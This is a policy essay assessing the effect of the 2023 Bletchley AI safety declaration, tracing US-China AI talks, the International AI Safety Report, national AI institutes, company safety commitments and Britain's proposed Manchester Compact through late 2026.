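China and the United States switched positions in Paris. China joined about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. The United States, by then under President Trump, did not sign. In his speech there, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and warned countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit just over a year earlier, also declined to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

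All three governments signed again in New Delhi, along with more than 80 others. But that declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the initiatives it lists are voluntary. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, a position the government evidently considered compatible with signing.

In the UN General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The two governments have agreed on general texts fairly regularly, but since Bletchley they have not jointly signed a summit text centred on the dangers of frontier AI.

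### Direct talks

The two governments have also talked without the British. On 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold official talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office, but in November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

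During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were cautious about the promised channels. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials were keener, because talks would show Washington something of China's progress and weak points. Chinese state media said the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race, Asia Times (2026) reported in July.

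The two governments held a first session on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions Bletchley. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

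*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Britain had judged in 2023 that talks about such testing could never include China. Sharing methods is much less than letting another government test a model, but it is more than the two countries had discussed at Bletchley.

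Little of this is working yet, as far as the public record shows. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged their countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules.

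The main result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military action. In the same week, his government tightened the chip controls again and moved to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

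### An open channel or a free gesture?

Bletchley may have made AI easier for American and Chinese officials to discuss in 2023, but the sequence of events does not show that it opened the channel between them. Officials from both countries agreed at the summit that frontier AI could be dangerous, and they began talks of their own soon afterwards. But they were already preparing the California meeting before the summit, and China's foreign minister had been in Washington for that purpose the week before. The Geneva talks then stalled. The present dialogue started under a different American president, in trade negotiations led by the Treasury, and both sides had reasons for wanting it that were unrelated to Bletchley.

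The sceptical reading fits more of the record. The declaration did not require either government to change a law, stop a project or give anyone access to a model. The United States kept its chip export controls, and Xi's own AI initiative had already called for human control of AI. China did not sign the later ministers' statement in Seoul, which was more specific.

The joint signature of 2023 still had some value as information, because governments do not sign everything. China chose not to sign in Seoul, and the United States and Britain chose not to sign in Paris. They seem to think that their names on a text can be used against them later, or at least that their own public and their allies will read something into a signature. By signing in 2023, Washington and Beijing showed that they were both willing to go on record that these systems could cause catastrophic harm, at a time when they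 were fighting over the chips needed to build them. They did not show that either would accept a limit because the other did.

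## What followed from the summit, and how much the declaration caused

Defenders of the declaration mainly claim that it began a process. The countries said they would build a shared scientific understanding, improve their ability to test AI, encourage companies to be more open and keep meeting. By December 2026 there had been some progress on each promise. But some of the work had started before 1 November 2023, and some came from separate agreements at the summit, so the declaration does not deserve all the credit.

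### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report most closely matches the declaration's first agenda point. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The countries had also promised to keep their understanding up to date as AI improved. A yearly report was too slow for that, so the team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

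About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a retrospective on an international law blog. Britain's technology department provided operational support, and representatives of thirty countries, including the United States and China, sat on an advisory panel. The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (anything from unreliable answers to loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, the environment, privacy and copyright. This was a broader idea of safety than the one in the declaration's agenda. In 2023 Sandra Wachter had complained that the summit neglected several of these subjects.

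It is harder to say what governments have done with the report, partly because it contains no policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities from scientists in several countries including the United States and China, explicitly builds on it. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of the same ideas probably reached companies through the code, though that may have owed more to him than to the report. The United States backed the first full edition but reportedly not the second.

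The report came from the summit, but not directly from the declaration. Ministers agreed to it in a separate statement on the second day, and the Carnegie Endowment had argued for an international panel of scientists before the summit. It is plausible that the United States and China found it easier to send people to the same panel after endorsing its general aim in the declaration the day before, but there is no direct evidence for this.

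### Public testing

The declaration did even less to bring about the British institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce that Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Six days before the countries published the declaration, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the institute.

The American institute can hardly have been a response to the declaration either, because Vice-President Harris announced it the same day. It was part of a package that followed Biden's executive order, and Britain's announcement the week before may have influenced the timing. Perrigo reported that Harris said the institute would write guidelines for evaluating risks and advise regulators on matters such as watermarking AI-generated material and algorithmic discrimination.

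Both bodies changed their names in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, including those from foreign models. The declaration had listed bias and fairness among its "critically important" issues, so both governments had narrowed their focus since Bletchley. But both kept their testers, and the Trump administration did so despite having revoked Biden's executive order.

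The declaration's wording matches later events most closely on international research. The countries had resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. In Seoul ten of them and the EU announced plans for cooperation between institutes, and in November 2024 an International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members have since run joint testing exercises. The network was not very inclusive, though, since Kenya was the only African member and China did not belong. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name in favour of "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

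The British government has since given its institute a larger role. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office offered other countries the institute's expertise and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government also budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But the institute is still a research body and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

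Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote in October that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its position is difficult partly because no British law obliges companies to hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

### What the companies promised

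Sunak's main announcement on the second day of the summit was that AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. Perrigo found the deal "light on details". Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access", and he did not explain how the new agreement differed, if it did. He also did not say whether governments would get a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only be able to send it questions, as any customer can.

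The vagueness soon mattered. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed the British institute anything close to pre-release testing. Access improved after the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies before release. The promise had some effect, but it took about a year to produce much. This access came from the safety-testing statement and direct dealings with the companies, while the declaration had only encouraged them to be open.

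The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further and were much more specific than anything in the declaration. Sixteen companies signed them in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit explaining what level of severe risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

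In 2025, after the deadline for these promises had passed, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had none. Publishing a policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

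Outsiders still depend on what the companies let them see. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the Labour MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The argument over Gemini is a good example of what a non-binding text can do, because parliamentarians could hold a company to its own commitments. But the company made those commitments at Seoul, and the practice of publishing safety frameworks began before Bletchley. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and seven companies published policies at Britain's request just before the summit. Some of this voluntary practice became law in September 2025, when California passed an act requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks. The declaration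 was at most one of several influences in that direction.

### From safety to impact

South Korea and France kept their promises to host further summits, but the agenda widened beyond safety. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came mostly under trust, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at the summit. India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, with "people, planet and progress" as its themes. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

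*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, described the Paris meeting as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI and found that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity" and wanted more focus on the risks at the next summit.

The later summits' shift away from the risks of frontier AI, the one subject that made Bletchley unusual, hurts the defenders' case more than anything else in the record. Ciaran Martin had argued that regular meetings matter because bureaucracies work to deadlines. He was partly right, since the deadlines produced a scientific report before each summit and a batch of company frameworks before Paris. But the countries at Bletchley had agreed only to meet again, which left each host free to choose the subject. There was also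 a reasonable argument for the change, because many of the countries that joined later had more to fear from missing out on AI than from frontier models, and critics in 2023 had asked for this kind of wider conversation.

The summit series continues, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. South Korea and France had already agreed to host summits by the time Britain published the declaration, so its line about meeting again in 2024 mostly recorded an existing plan.

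### Binding rules and the Manchester Compact

The declaration's second agenda point was for each country to build its own policies. In Britain, Labour won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the new government had yet to act. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a debate on whether there was a case for a general AI bill, and said there was (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Breese (2026) reported for openDemocracy, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that by October ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

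According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government now wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation. This is similar to Sunak's approach in 2023, which Labour attacked at the time. Blaming the declaration for the delay would be unfair, because ministers are waiting for a new agreement, which they hope to reach in 2027.

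Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 without such a plan. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. By September, Burnham was offering Britain to the UN General Assembly as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

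On 30 November Burnham gave MPs the details. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
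- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Most countries at Bletchley could have accepted the first and last of these, which are close to the declaration's language on human intent and misuse. Incident reporting and independent checks go further than the declaration. Burnham told MPs that the checkers might work inside the companies' laboratories. But the compact is still a proposal, and nobody has said whether it would be binding.

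The government's announcement does not mention Bletchley, though at the hearing Burnham did credit Sunak with setting up the institute, which he called "a global asset". Burnham also had a more immediate reason to act. The day before, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said they remained highly uncertain. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people in the AI companies were asking for intervention.

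Bletchley therefore seems to have influenced the compact mainly through the institute, which did not result from the declaration. If Britain had not built a body that could test these models, Burnham would have had to rely much more on the companies for information.

Writing for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. Sunak got both on board in 2023 by asking for very little, while Burnham is asking for more. The G20 also works by consensus and includes Russia, Argentina, Mexico and South Africa, none of which was at Bletchley. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, identifies further obstacles in pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the government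 and a tight timetable. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that the timetable will hold, given Burnham's first four months in office. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Later assessments of Britain's role have been more favourable than many from 2023. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Britain had become "a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts". They quote Kyle, once a critic of Sunak's caution, claiming in January 2025 that Britain had provided global leadership on AI safety. But they think Britain's leverage is limited because it lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. The full title of the Opinio Juris retrospective refers to a "sharp turn" in British policy. Within one week in February 2025, Britain declined to sign the Paris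 statement and removed "safety" from its institute's name.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) is more pessimistic about the whole approach, warning that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Events in Britain since then fit that view fairly well. A few months of faster AI progress and more cyberattacks made AI safety a priority for the incoming prime minister, which three years of summits had not done.

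Most of these verdicts are about Britain or the summits, and the effect of the declaration itself is harder to judge. If the delegates had met at Bletchley and made the same side agreements but published no joint text, Britain and the United States would still have had their institutes. The companies had already published their policies, and the next two hosts had volunteered. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed that Britain convene a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. Only the scientific report and the research network might have looked different, because both needed governments to agree that frontier AI was worth studying together.

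A defender could reply that a summit without a statement would have looked like a failure, and that fewer governments would then have bothered with Seoul. That may well be true, but almost any text the countries could all accept would have avoided this. It also doesn't follow that endorsing the declaration drew governments into the later work. New Zealand and Mexico were not at Bletchley, yet both backed the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024 and had representatives on the scientific report's advisory panel. New Zealand did not join the declaration until that October, and Mexico never has.
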